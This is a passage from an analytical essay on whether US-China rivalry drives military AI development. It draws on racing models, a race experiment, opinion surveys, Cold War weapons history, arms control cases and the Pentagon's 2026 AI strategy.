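Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a side that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, knowledge is often harmful because states choose only once and can use what they know only to decide how many precautions to drop. States that watch each other for years, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, can also use their knowledge to respond when a rival speeds up, which makes speeding up less attractive. This assumption seems closer to the real relationship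 between the United States and China.

### What people did in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to act as a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and earned them more that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level.

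Unsafe choices increased the risk of a setback, which would make a winning or tied player lose everything they had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60 per cent group who chose unsafe development in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent risk of a setback.

The main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict how often they chose unsafe development. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which did differ from the other two. The estimates suggest that people took more chances when the risk was low.

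They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had. In one analysis, this multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. The effect was weaker in the type of analysis they had registered beforehand, where it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

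The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being behind was linked to more unsafe choices after rounds in which both players had chosen safe development, but the link was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis, and barely (*p* = 0.048). In a simpler version, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment better supports the idea that recklessness spreads from one player to another than the idea that it comes from being behind.

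The experiment also cannot show that competition causes recklessness, because every participant had a rival. Participants playing alone might have taken just as many risks, since unsafe development was more rewarding in every round.

States may be more or less cautious than the experiment's paid volunteers. A government has advisers, test ranges and months to think, and it answers to people who may die if it is wrong. But the officials who decide may not suffer the consequences, whereas the players risked their own earnings. The experiment is useful mainly as a check on the models. It suggests that real people respond more to a rival's last move than to moderate differences in risk, but historical evidence is needed to tell whether defence ministries do the same.

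### Whether the public accepts AI weapons more readily when rivals build them

Voters may push governments in the same direction. In a 2018 survey by Brookings, a Washington think tank, 30 per cent of American internet users thought that the United States should develop AI for warfare and 39 per cent thought it should not. When respondents were told that adversaries were already developing such weapons, support rose to 45 per cent and opposition fell to 25 per cent.

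Gallup found a similar pattern in 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Americans opposed developing AI weapons by 48 to 39 per cent, but changed their minds when asked to suppose that another country was developing them. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, found that people who saw more competition from other countries were more likely to support lethal autonomous weapons. People with favourable views of militarism, American hegemony and AI in general were also more likely to support them, so the link with perceived competition may partly reflect a broader outlook.

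The wording of a question can change people's opinions even when it doesn't mention a rival. An early experiment in Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) found much more support for autonomous weapons when the researcher described them positively.

Other results suggest that public support for a weapon depends on more than whether it would hurt an enemy. For *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support for these weapons was highest in China. In all four countries, people responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

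The Brookings and Gallup surveys instead asked about a rival building the same weapon. A fear of lacking a weapon that others have would explain both sets of results. But people can want their country to develop a weapon without agreeing to skip its safety tests, so these surveys are clearer evidence of a willingness to compete than of a willingness to accept accidents.

### How armed forces test new weapons

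In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which armed forces deploy AI systems before they finish testing them. He thinks armed forces are already fairly tolerant of accidents because training and combat are dangerous. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war.

Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 people. In April 2000, an Osprey descended too fast, went out of control and crashed, killing 19. When a V-22 descends quickly at low forward speed, one of its rotors can pass through its own disturbed air and lose lift, a condition called vortex ring state.

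According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the original plan was to test how the aircraft handled in 103 conditions, including some that would have explored vortex ring state. Managers cut the list to 49, and crews flew only 33. Several of the tests that were never flown involved low speed and a heavy load.

More testing might not have prevented the crash. Investigators blamed pilot error and a descent far faster than the flight manual allowed, Paul Lewis reported in FlightGlobal. But the military's own legal investigators worried that a crew could get into such a situation so easily. The missing tests could have shown pilots and engineers more clearly how close they were to the limit.

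The V-22 case is good evidence that armed forces cut tests under pressure, but the pressure did not come from a foreign rival. GAO attributed the cuts to cost and schedule. It also found that managers across the Pentagon had a reason to put off difficult tests, since a failed test could make a programme look bad and reduce its funding. The case would support the realist explanation only if rivalry created similar deadlines. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new AI models may be one, since officials justify the haste by citing competition.

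Armed forces also have strong reasons to want reliable weapons. Soldiers have to trust their equipment, commanders want to control their own forces, and military specifications often require equipment to be more robust than commercial ones do, even if that makes it heavier or harder to use. These pressures had some effect on the V-22. The Pentagon postponed full production after GAO's findings. When test flights resumed, crews had to finish each stage before starting the next, and they made rapid descents their first priority.

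Slow bureaucracy does not guarantee careful testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first idea to first operational deployment. Yet it went into production before its first test flight, a decision the Pentagon's top buyer later called "acquisition malpractice".

AI could weaken the pressure for reliability, because its failures can be harder to see. A crashed aircraft is obvious, but a program that puts the wrong building on a target list may leave no clear trace. After the strike on the school in Minab, officials could not agree on whether AI was to blame. Engineers also know less about how to test AI. In 2019, the research organisation RAND found that the Pentagon's methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications were safe and worked as intended. The Pentagon has since set up new procedures, but the systems it must test have also become far more complex.

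### The missile gap

A state can take extra risks to catch up with a rival that is actually behind it. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He was exaggerating. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet leaders hoped the United States would conclude it was hopelessly behind, give up the race and accept Soviet demands.

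The United States sped up its missile program. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States tested its first in 1958. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors use the case to show how secrecy can make a race more dangerous. Their model suggests that the United States might have competed less if the Soviet Union had been able to prove a large lead. Since it could not, American officials guessed that they were behind but could still catch up. Fear of Germany also spurred work on the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

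But fear of falling behind explains only part of the missile build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. An offensive realist could say that it was extending its lead. The programme may also have gained enough momentum and support at home to continue without the fear that had started it.

A mistake like this could last longer with AI, because a rival's software is much harder to inspect than its missiles.

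## The argument that military AI is inevitable

Officials who fear falling behind often also argue that military AI is coming whatever one country does, so a country that holds back only makes itself weaker. The physicist Edward Teller made much the same argument about the hydrogen bomb in a letter to his colleague Enrico Fermi in October 1945. He wrote that if the bomb was possible, it was "out of our powers to prevent it", and they could only delay it by some years.

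Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The technology can be built.
2. Some rival will build it.
3. No agreement will stop the rival.
4. Being without it is worse than having it.
5. Therefore, this state should build it.

Each premise may be likely without all four being likely together. A government that is 80 per cent sure of each one, given that the ones before it are true, should be only about 41 per cent sure of all four. That could still be reason enough to build military AI, just as a small chance of fire is reason enough to buy insurance. But building it as a precaution is a choice, which the government can weigh against other policies.

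The argument also assumes that a rival's decision to build military AI does not depend on what this state does. If the United States and China each build mainly because the other does, each can truthfully cite the other's programme as a reason for its own, even though its own is part of the reason for the other's.

### What people mean by "inevitable"

Some people who call a technology inevitable mean that each discovery suggests the next, which someone will make sooner or later. Early nuclear physics gives this idea some support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. Some describe how the physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built a bomb, with limited success at best. Soviet spies later got past the much stricter security of the American bomb project.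 Ideas are hard to keep secret, but building a bomb also took enormous factories, which existed only because a government decided to pay for them.

Others who call military AI inevitable mean that competition favors the states that adopt it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe defends this view, which he calls "military-economic adaptationism", in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argues that societies may choose different tools, but those that choose less effective ones tend to lose wars or markets, and then either copy the winners or fall under their control. Over time, competition pushes the survivors to develop in similar ways, even if none of their leaders wanted this.

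Dafoe attaches conditions to this theory, most importantly the scale of analysis. Competition may seem to leave little room for choice across many states and a whole century, but within one ministry over five years, officials argue and make decisions that could have gone either way. Competition also has to be strong enough that states suffer for bad choices. Japan's rulers restricted gun-making from the early seventeenth century and did little to improve their firearms for more than 200 years. They could do this because the country's civil wars had ended and no foreign power seriously threatened it. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed within a few decades.

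Teller made a different claim, that he and his colleagues could not change the outcome. Officials often say the same of a single state, but how true this is depends on the state. If Belgium gave up military AI, China's decisions would hardly change. The United States has the companies that build the strongest models and can restrict many of the chips that others need, so its decisions affect at least how soon other countries get the technology. Even Teller accepted that a delay of some years was possible, which could be valuable if engineers used the time to learn how to test a dangerous system.

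A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the others. If Dafoe is right, all the major armies will probably use AI in fifty years, but a leading state could still influence when they start and what kinds they use.

### How supporters and opponents use the argument

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan panel that the US Congress set up, made the most careful official case that military AI is inevitable. Its 2019 interim report urged the armed forces not to let debates over ethics and human control "paralyze AI development", according to Breaking Defense (2019). The panel based this advice partly on the choices America's competitors were making.

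*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of NSCAI's 2021 final report, opposes a global ban on autonomous weapons. It argues that because states had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, a ban might be too vague or might cover weapons the United States already had. It also argues that nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would need access to a weapon's code at short notice and states would refuse in order to protect the weapon's secrets.

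Their last objection was that a ban would put pressure mainly on states that obey international law, because promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". They also argued that if America's allies signed and the United States did not, their forces would find it harder to fight together.

The commissioners argued that rivals were already building such weapons. They cited a Chinese company that advertised its Blowfish A3 drone as able to carry out lethal strikes autonomously, and Russia's use of ground robots with limited autonomy in Syria, where the robots performed poorly. The Russian example is good evidence that a rival will try a weapon before it is ready, but it does little to show that other states need such weapons.

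NSCAI was open to rules on specific types of weapon if states found a way to verify them. It also wanted the United States, Russia and China to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, though it conceded that nobody could verify compliance. It reasoned that states would have less incentive to automate their own launch decisions if they were confident that others would not automate theirs. This describes a stag hunt, in which even an unverified promise can help, although NSCAI called it a classic prisoner's dilemma. NSCAI never showed that every kind of autonomous weapon creates a prisoner's dilemma.

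*U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) quotes Mary Wareham, a campaigner against these weapons, who objected that the commission's focus on matching Chinese and Russian investment "only serves to encourage arms races".

Opponents of autonomous weapons have also used a version of the inevitability argument. In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), AI and robotics researchers warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with developing them, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". They argued that the weapons need no rare or expensive materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and they would eventually reach terrorists and warlords. More than 34,000 people have signed the letter.

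The letter's signatories and NSCAI agree on what happens after one power moves, but disagree about whether anyone can stop the first move. The signatories wanted to stop it by banning offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. But if, as they argued, the weapons are cheap and need nothing unusual to build, cheating on the ban will be cheap too. By 2021, according to NSCAI, military powers large and small were pursuing these weapons, so anyone who took the letter's prediction literally had less reason by then to expect a ban to work.

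### The hydrogen bomb

On 31 January 1950, President Harry Truman met three advisers for about seven minutes to decide whether the United States should try to build a hydrogen bomb. He reportedly asked whether the Russians could build one, and when the advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice.

Truman acted on the assumption that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but nobody knew at the time whether anyone could build one. In August 1950, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* described it as "still impossible" to say whether any such weapon was feasible or economically sensible. The assumption turned out to be correct. American physicists found a workable design in early 1951 and tested it in November 1952.

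He was more justified in expecting the Soviet Union to try to build a hydrogen bomb. A group of physicists under Igor Tamm, including Andrei Sakharov, had started work on one in June 1948. Sakharov later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen any American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have carried on regardless.

It is much less clear that the United States had to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb in 1950. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb the year before. In response, the US Atomic Energy Commission considered a weapon that could destroy 100 square miles or more, according to its memo in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), met under Robert Oppenheimer late that October and opposed the plan. Most members present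 wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to develop the weapon. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against it.

The advisers also disputed that the country would be in danger without the hydrogen bomb. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, they thought American atomic bombs would deter the Soviet Union even if it built a hydrogen bomb first, and that a crash programme would divert resources from making atomic bombs.

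Later evidence favours the advisers on this point. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) explains that the Soviet Union first tested a design like the American one three years after the American test. The device it tested in August 1953, often cited as evidence that it was only ten months behind, was a boosted fission bomb. The physicist Herbert York concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically correct. Truman could not have known how long the Soviet Union would take, so his caution was understandable. But he probably had time to try the pledge before committing himself, and because he did not, the case cannot show whether it would have failed.

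### Weapons that states gave up

Biological weapons provide the best evidence that rivals cheat. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 the superpowers and many other countries signed a convention banning these weapons. The convention has no inspectors. Over the next two decades, the Soviet Union built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

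NSCAI's warning about empty promises fits this history well, since a rival built biological weapons despite the agreement. Yet the United States went without them throughout, and it is hard to see how this damaged its security. It could threaten nuclear retaliation against a biological attack, and germs are difficult to aim and may infect the side that uses them.

This is only limited evidence about AI. A country without nuclear weapons might have felt much less safe, and an army has far more everyday uses for AI than for anthrax.

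An agreement on blinding lasers seems to have held better. In 1995, a Chinese state company was marketing a portable laser, the ZM-87, that could injure soldiers' eyes, and the United States was developing lasers with similar effects. Even so, states agreed that October to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States had resisted a ban, but it changed its policy that autumn and later joined, as did China and Russia. This agreement has no inspectors either, but no army is known to have adopted blinding lasers on a large scale.

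The ban is narrow, which probably helped. It covers lasers designed to blind, but armies can still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs, even if those sometimes injure eyes by accident, so negotiators did not have to define an acceptable laser in general. A reply to NSCAI in Just Security made a similar proposal, to rule out autonomous weapons that target people directly. But a blinding laser is a distinct piece of equipment, while software that recognises vehicles might need little more than new training data to recognise people.

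States probably gave up blinding lasers in large part because the weapons were of little use. If so, whether an agreement survives may depend less on inspection than on how useful the weapon is, which is also the hardest thing to judge in advance.

Governments have often misjudged their rivals' progress. American engineers spent 15 years and about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered bomber meant to stay in the air for days. In December 1958, the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was already testing one. Some people wanted to speed up the American project to catch up, but the Soviet aircraft did not exist. President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961 because a useful aircraft was still a remote prospect.

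Poison gas worked, but it gave neither side a significant advantage in the First World War. Scharre notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that German interest in gas came partly from fear of French research. Both sides ended up using it, and more soldiers suffered.

Whether states agree to limit a weapon can depend as much on timing as on the weapon itself. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have taken over all dangerous nuclear work. Research that Hatz reviews suggests that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. But the superpowers agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, when each could devastate the other and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The failure of the Baruch Plan did not mean that nuclear agreements could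 never work.

### Some military AI, or this system now

Armies will very likely use some AI. Commercial companies have already built most of the technology, it saves labour on dull tasks such as sorting photographs, and even campaigners mainly want to ban particular weapons. But officials also use "inevitable" to defend much more specific decisions about which systems to field, how quickly to field them and which safeguards to drop. Competition between states is weak evidence that most of these decisions are inevitable.

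American policy is a counterexample, because the United States has kept a safeguard without waiting for its rivals to match it. Since 2012, senior Pentagon officials have had to approve lethal autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the weapons enter service. In 2021, NSCAI found that Russia and China had published nothing equivalent, but it still praised the rule as a reason to trust American weapons.

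The pressure also varies by task. If a navy required human approval for every shot at an incoming missile, it might respond too slowly to save the ship. There is no such deadline when a program suggests which buildings to bomb next week, so people can take an extra day to check its suggestions with little disadvantage. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force, as the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame notes. Rivalry with China may explain that ambition, but it does not explain why new models should enter service within 30 days rather than 90.

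Defenders of speed can fairly reply that delays add up. If each of twelve safeguards adds a month, a programme that keeps them all finishes a year late. That is a reason to compare the delay each safeguard causes with the harm it prevents, but an official who believes that competition leaves no choice has no reason to make the comparison.

### Whether the belief makes itself true

People who believe an AI race is under way can create one by acting on that belief. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examine this possibility in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which considers the risks of talking about a race as well as those of an actual race. They worry that people will cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict will become more likely, and they look for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

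The stag hunt shows how talk could have this effect. With the payoffs used earlier, a state holds back only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will hold back too. Suppose two states each put that chance at 70 per cent, so both hold back. If speeches about an inevitable race lower both estimates to 60 per cent, both arm, and each can cite the other's arming as proof that the speeches were right. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference, because both states would have armed anyway.

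Something like this seems to have happened with biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon had ended the American one. They assumed the Americans were just hiding it better, so they were trying to keep up with a programme that no longer existed.

Critics see the same danger in American talk about AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach general AI, and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critique that calls the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance largely a fiction. The critique's main evidence is that almost everyone who promotes the strong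 version of this story is in the West, and that many of them stand to gain from investment or looser regulation. Like Rendall and colleagues, Werner worries in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) that such talk could draw China into a race, but notes that it also helps win government support.

This criticism is stronger for general AI than for ordinary military AI. China may not be racing to build superintelligence, but NSCAI had already found it exporting armed drones with autonomous functions, and American speeches cannot be the only reason for those exports. Biden administration officials also believed in the race themselves. They told Axios journalists in private that they judged every move by whether it would keep China from winning.

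The obvious objection is that a rival can exploit a government that refuses to believe in a race. Sakharov thought Stalin would have done so, and Germany did so after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have military aircraft or tanks, so from the mid-1920s its army secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. This experience helped Germany rearm quickly in the 1930s, and its neighbours suffered badly as a result. But the Soviet Union gained very little from breaking the ban on biological weapons, because the United States had other means of deterring an attack.

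A government deciding whether to hold back on a particular kind of military AI needs to know how soon it would find out if its rival cheated, and what else would protect it. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended research on ways to show other countries that a weapon's software works as intended without revealing how the weapon operates. That research would be useful even if the rival proved untrustworthy.

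## How the United States and China have reacted to each other

If rivalry drives military AI, the record of American and Chinese decisions since 2014 should show each country responding to the other. Three tests help to tell a response from a coincidence:

1. **Timing.** A government cannot react to something that has not happened yet, and it needs time to react to something that has.
2. **Private reasons.** Officials who want money have a motive to exaggerate a foreign threat in public, so what they write to each other is better evidence.
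3. **Match.** A programme that responds to a threat should do something about that threat.

Similar purchases are the weakest evidence that the two countries are reacting to each other, because two armies that adopt the same technology will often buy similar things even if neither is watching the other.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | The Pentagon launches what becomes the Third Offset Strategy | |
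| 2015 | | Industrial plans promote robotics and "Internet Plus" |
| March 2016 | Google's AlphaGo beats a Go champion | |
| May 2016 | | Three-year AI plan |
| October 2016 | National AI research plan | |
| April 2017 | Project Maven | |
| July 2017 | | AI development plan to 2030 |
| September 2025 | | Beijing parade with combat drones |
| January 2026 | Pentagon AI strategy | |
| March 2026 | Anduril starts making combat drones in Ohio | |

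### The Third Offset Strategy

The Pentagon uses "offset" to mean making up for an enemy's advantage with better technology. The United States did this with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. Its third attempt relied heavily on robotics, autonomous systems, advanced computing and AI.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, closely followed American work on military AI. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) reviewed Chinese-language plans, articles and technical papers and found that the PLA feared a "generational gap" between its forces and America's, and a "technological surprise attack" if it did not keep pace. The PLA had already fallen behind once, when information technology changed warfare, and President Xi Jinping urged it to close the gap as fast as possible.

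The Chinese studies are the clearest case of China reacting to an American programme, because they came after the strategy and discussed it by name. They were not secret, but officers and military academics wrote many of them for each other, so they are probably more candid than a foreign ministry statement. The PLA authors also favoured much the same uses of AI as the Pentagon, such as unmanned weapons and software to help commanders decide. But the reaction was mostly in their thinking. The PLA was funding many AI projects by 2017, but Kania found no sign that it had a formal AI strategy.

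The Third Offset was itself partly a reaction to China. Since the 1990s the PLA had been developing "trump card" weapons to attack weak points in the networks that connect American forces. Jiang Zemin, China's leader at the time, wanted the weapons that the enemy feared most. Chinese officers could reply that they needed such weapons only because American forces were so much stronger. Which country appears to be reacting therefore depends on where the account begins.

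### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) held high-level seminars on the match. Kania (2017) writes in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that the PLA's thinking about AI was influenced "not by a war but by a game". PLA strategists thought planning a war was comparable to playing Go, and concluded that AI could play a large part in command. When AlphaGo played the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, China's censors forbade websites to show the match live.

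DeepMind, a company in London, built AlphaGo as a research project, not for the Pentagon. Although a realist could argue that the match still showed what a rival's industry could do, the PLA would probably have been nearly as impressed if a Canadian laboratory had built the program. Its response is therefore better evidence that armies are drawn to new technology than that they are reacting to a rival.

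The match also cannot have started China's interest in AI. The government published its *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* in May 2016, only two months after Lee's defeat, and the plan's stated purpose, in the translation by Georgetown University's CSET, is to carry out a policy from 2015. The head of the Chinese search company Baidu had been calling for a national "China Brain" project since 2015.

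China's more ambitious plan of July 2017 is better evidence of a reaction. In it, China's cabinet says that the major developed countries are using AI to become more competitive and protect their national security, and that China must seize the initiative (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The Obama administration had published an AI research plan nine months earlier.

But the cabinet gave many other reasons for the plan. It wanted a new source of growth as the economy slowed, help with an ageing population and pollution, better medical care, and early warning of changes in public mood that might threaten "social stability". Its numerical targets were economic, including a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) reports that a vice minister, Wang Zhigang, presented the plan as a step towards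 growth based on innovation. Foreign competition probably made the plan more urgent and ambitious, but China would very likely have had an AI plan without it.

### The origins of Maven

Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a memo to senior officials. In the memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he wrote that the armed forces needed AI to keep their advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". But the first task he set was to automate the analysis of drone video for the campaign against Islamic State, which was not a serious rival in AI.

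American drones were recording far more video than people could watch. According to the Department of War, analysts faced millions of hours of it, and the first software was to look for 38 kinds of object. Jack Shanahan, the general who helped to set up Maven, said "we had a problem we could not solve without AI" in a *New York Times* report that The Indian Express carried as *Mutually automated destruction*. He said no military laboratory could produce results in less than a couple of years.

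The fight against Islamic State explains Maven's first task, analyzing drone video, better than it explains Work's larger aims. He had also worried that competitors' machines might decide faster than people, and he told colleagues that the whole department had to do much more with AI and move much faster. He may have chosen drone video because it was a practical place to begin. Rivalry with China and Russia may therefore explain why he wanted AI throughout the armed forces, but the United States had good reason to build this tool even without that rivalry.

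Maven and China's 2017 plan, two of the best-known moves in the supposed race, were largely independent. Work signed his memo before the plan existed, and the Chinese cabinet finished the plan only ten weeks later, which left little time to respond to the memo.

Maven began as a modest project to find militants in drone video, but those origins may not reassure China now. Google withdrew after its employees protested, Palantir took over in 2019, and the software has since helped to choose targets in a war against a large state.

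### Intelligentised warfare

Chinese officers call the kind of war they expect "intelligentised". In 2020 Xi Jinping summarised the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in three steps, which *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) explains. Mechanisation gives the army modern weapons in large numbers. Informatisation connects them and collects their data. Intelligentisation uses AI to manage this data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. Some PLA thinkers expect a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human minds to follow.

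The third step follows from the second with or without an American threat. *Battlefield Singularity* reports that by 2017 informatisation had left the PLA with data that it struggled to process and use, a problem close to the one Shanahan described in Washington. Both militaries had spent years buying sensors and then needed software to interpret the data. This is good evidence of parallel modernisation. Horowitz, who has worked on autonomous weapons at the Pentagon, made a similar point when he told the *New York Times* that nobody talks about an electricity arms race.

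Other parts of the doctrine are hard to explain without the United States. The PLA wants to match or surpass the American military by the middle of the century. Kania thought the PLA might use swarms of drones to overwhelm the defences of American aircraft carriers. Few other navies have large carriers, so a swarm built for this purpose would be much more clearly a response to the United States than better software for sorting images would be.

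The PLA's interest in AI seems to reflect ambition as well as fear of falling behind. In 2017, Kania described an army afraid that a generational gap would open. Wang and colleagues report that by 2025 Fu Wanjuan, a professor at China's National University of Defense Technology, was writing that the PLA's strategy was to create such a gap with the armed forces of developed countries. Kania (2021) also found that the PLA saw AI as a "unique opportunity" to gain an advantage. Offensive realists would expect this kind of ambition, though Fu's article is not a statement of official policy.

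Purchasing records show more directly what the PLA wants. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, focusing on command, communications, surveillance and targeting. The PLA wrote these for suppliers and had little reason to fill them with propaganda. But they are much weaker evidence of why the PLA wants the technology, since better targeting software, for example, would help against any enemy.

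China also wants commercial companies to work with its armed forces, under a policy called civil-military fusion. The 2017 plan calls for the military and civilian sectors to share technology with each other, and companies have joined military research and procurement. Contract records show the PLA trying to buy AI from newer vendors as well as its usual state-owned contractors, according to CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026).

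The Pentagon has also turned to commercial suppliers. Neither country needed to copy the other, because companies had built much of the best AI in both. The military's relationship with these companies is less comfortable in the United States, where Google could leave Project Maven and the Pentagon later clashed with Anthropic over limits on military use.

### The Beijing parade and Anduril's drones

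In September 2025, Xi watched a military parade in Beijing with Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un. The parade included several models of drone that could fly into battle beside fighter jets without a pilot. Three American defence and intelligence officials told the *New York Times* that the Pentagon had concluded its own combat drones were lagging behind China's. Officials then pressed American companies to speed up.

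In March 2026, the defence company Anduril began making self-flying drones near Columbus, Ohio, three months early. The drones looked similar to the Chinese ones. The Indian Express reported that one defence official called this part of an effort to close the gap with China.

This is the closest thing to a direct reaction in the public record, but it is a small one. Production started ahead of a schedule that already existed. The US Air Force had chosen Anduril in April 2024 as one of two companies to develop this kind of drone, and Anduril announced its Ohio factory in January 2025, eight months before the parade. The parade could therefore have sped up production by three months at most, and Anduril had its own reasons to deliver early because it wants more orders.

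The evidence about motives is also weak. The officials described private conclusions, but they spoke anonymously to a newspaper, and claiming a gap with China helps anyone asking Congress for money.

Anduril's drones resemble the Chinese ones, but if Chinese drones threatened American air bases, the United States might gain more from interceptors or concrete shelters. Officials may have feared lacking something that China had, much as the Americans in the Brookings and Gallup surveys did. The two air forces may also have reached the same design separately, because sending drones ahead of an expensive fighter appeals to both.

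It is also unclear whether the Chinese drones were a response to American ones. The US Air Force had discussed its plans openly for years, so Chinese designers had time to react. But China was already strong in this field. At an air show in Zhuhai in 2016, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison and showed an animated film of them destroying a missile launcher. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, found that China's supposedly intelligent weapons grew out of its existing work on drones and missiles, and that outsiders had trouble judging how sophisticated they were.

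### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

Four months after the parade, on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Department of War, sent the department's AI strategy to its senior leaders. He wrote of an "AI arms race" but never named China. He claimed that the United States was ahead of its "adversaries" in the military use of AI and had to build on this lead. This claim need not contradict what officials said about drones, since a country can lead in language models and trail in unmanned aircraft.

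His judgement that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" is an instruction more than a finding. Hegseth told his staff that they "must accept" it and specified how they should act on it:

- Officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war".
- They should remove "blockers" to rapid experiments and fielding, a list that includes rules on testing, certification and permission to operate new systems.
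- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not set by law.
- Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

The Department of War will measure how quickly it deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but the strategy does not require a count of accidents. An official will therefore have a figure to report for fielding a system early, but may have none for delaying a system to fix a fault.

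This haste is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's confidence. In the racing model of Armstrong and his co-authors, a leader with a larger advantage can take more precautions and still win. Hegseth may have thought that the American lead was small or would not last, or he may have wanted to reform a slow bureaucracy for reasons that had little to do with China.

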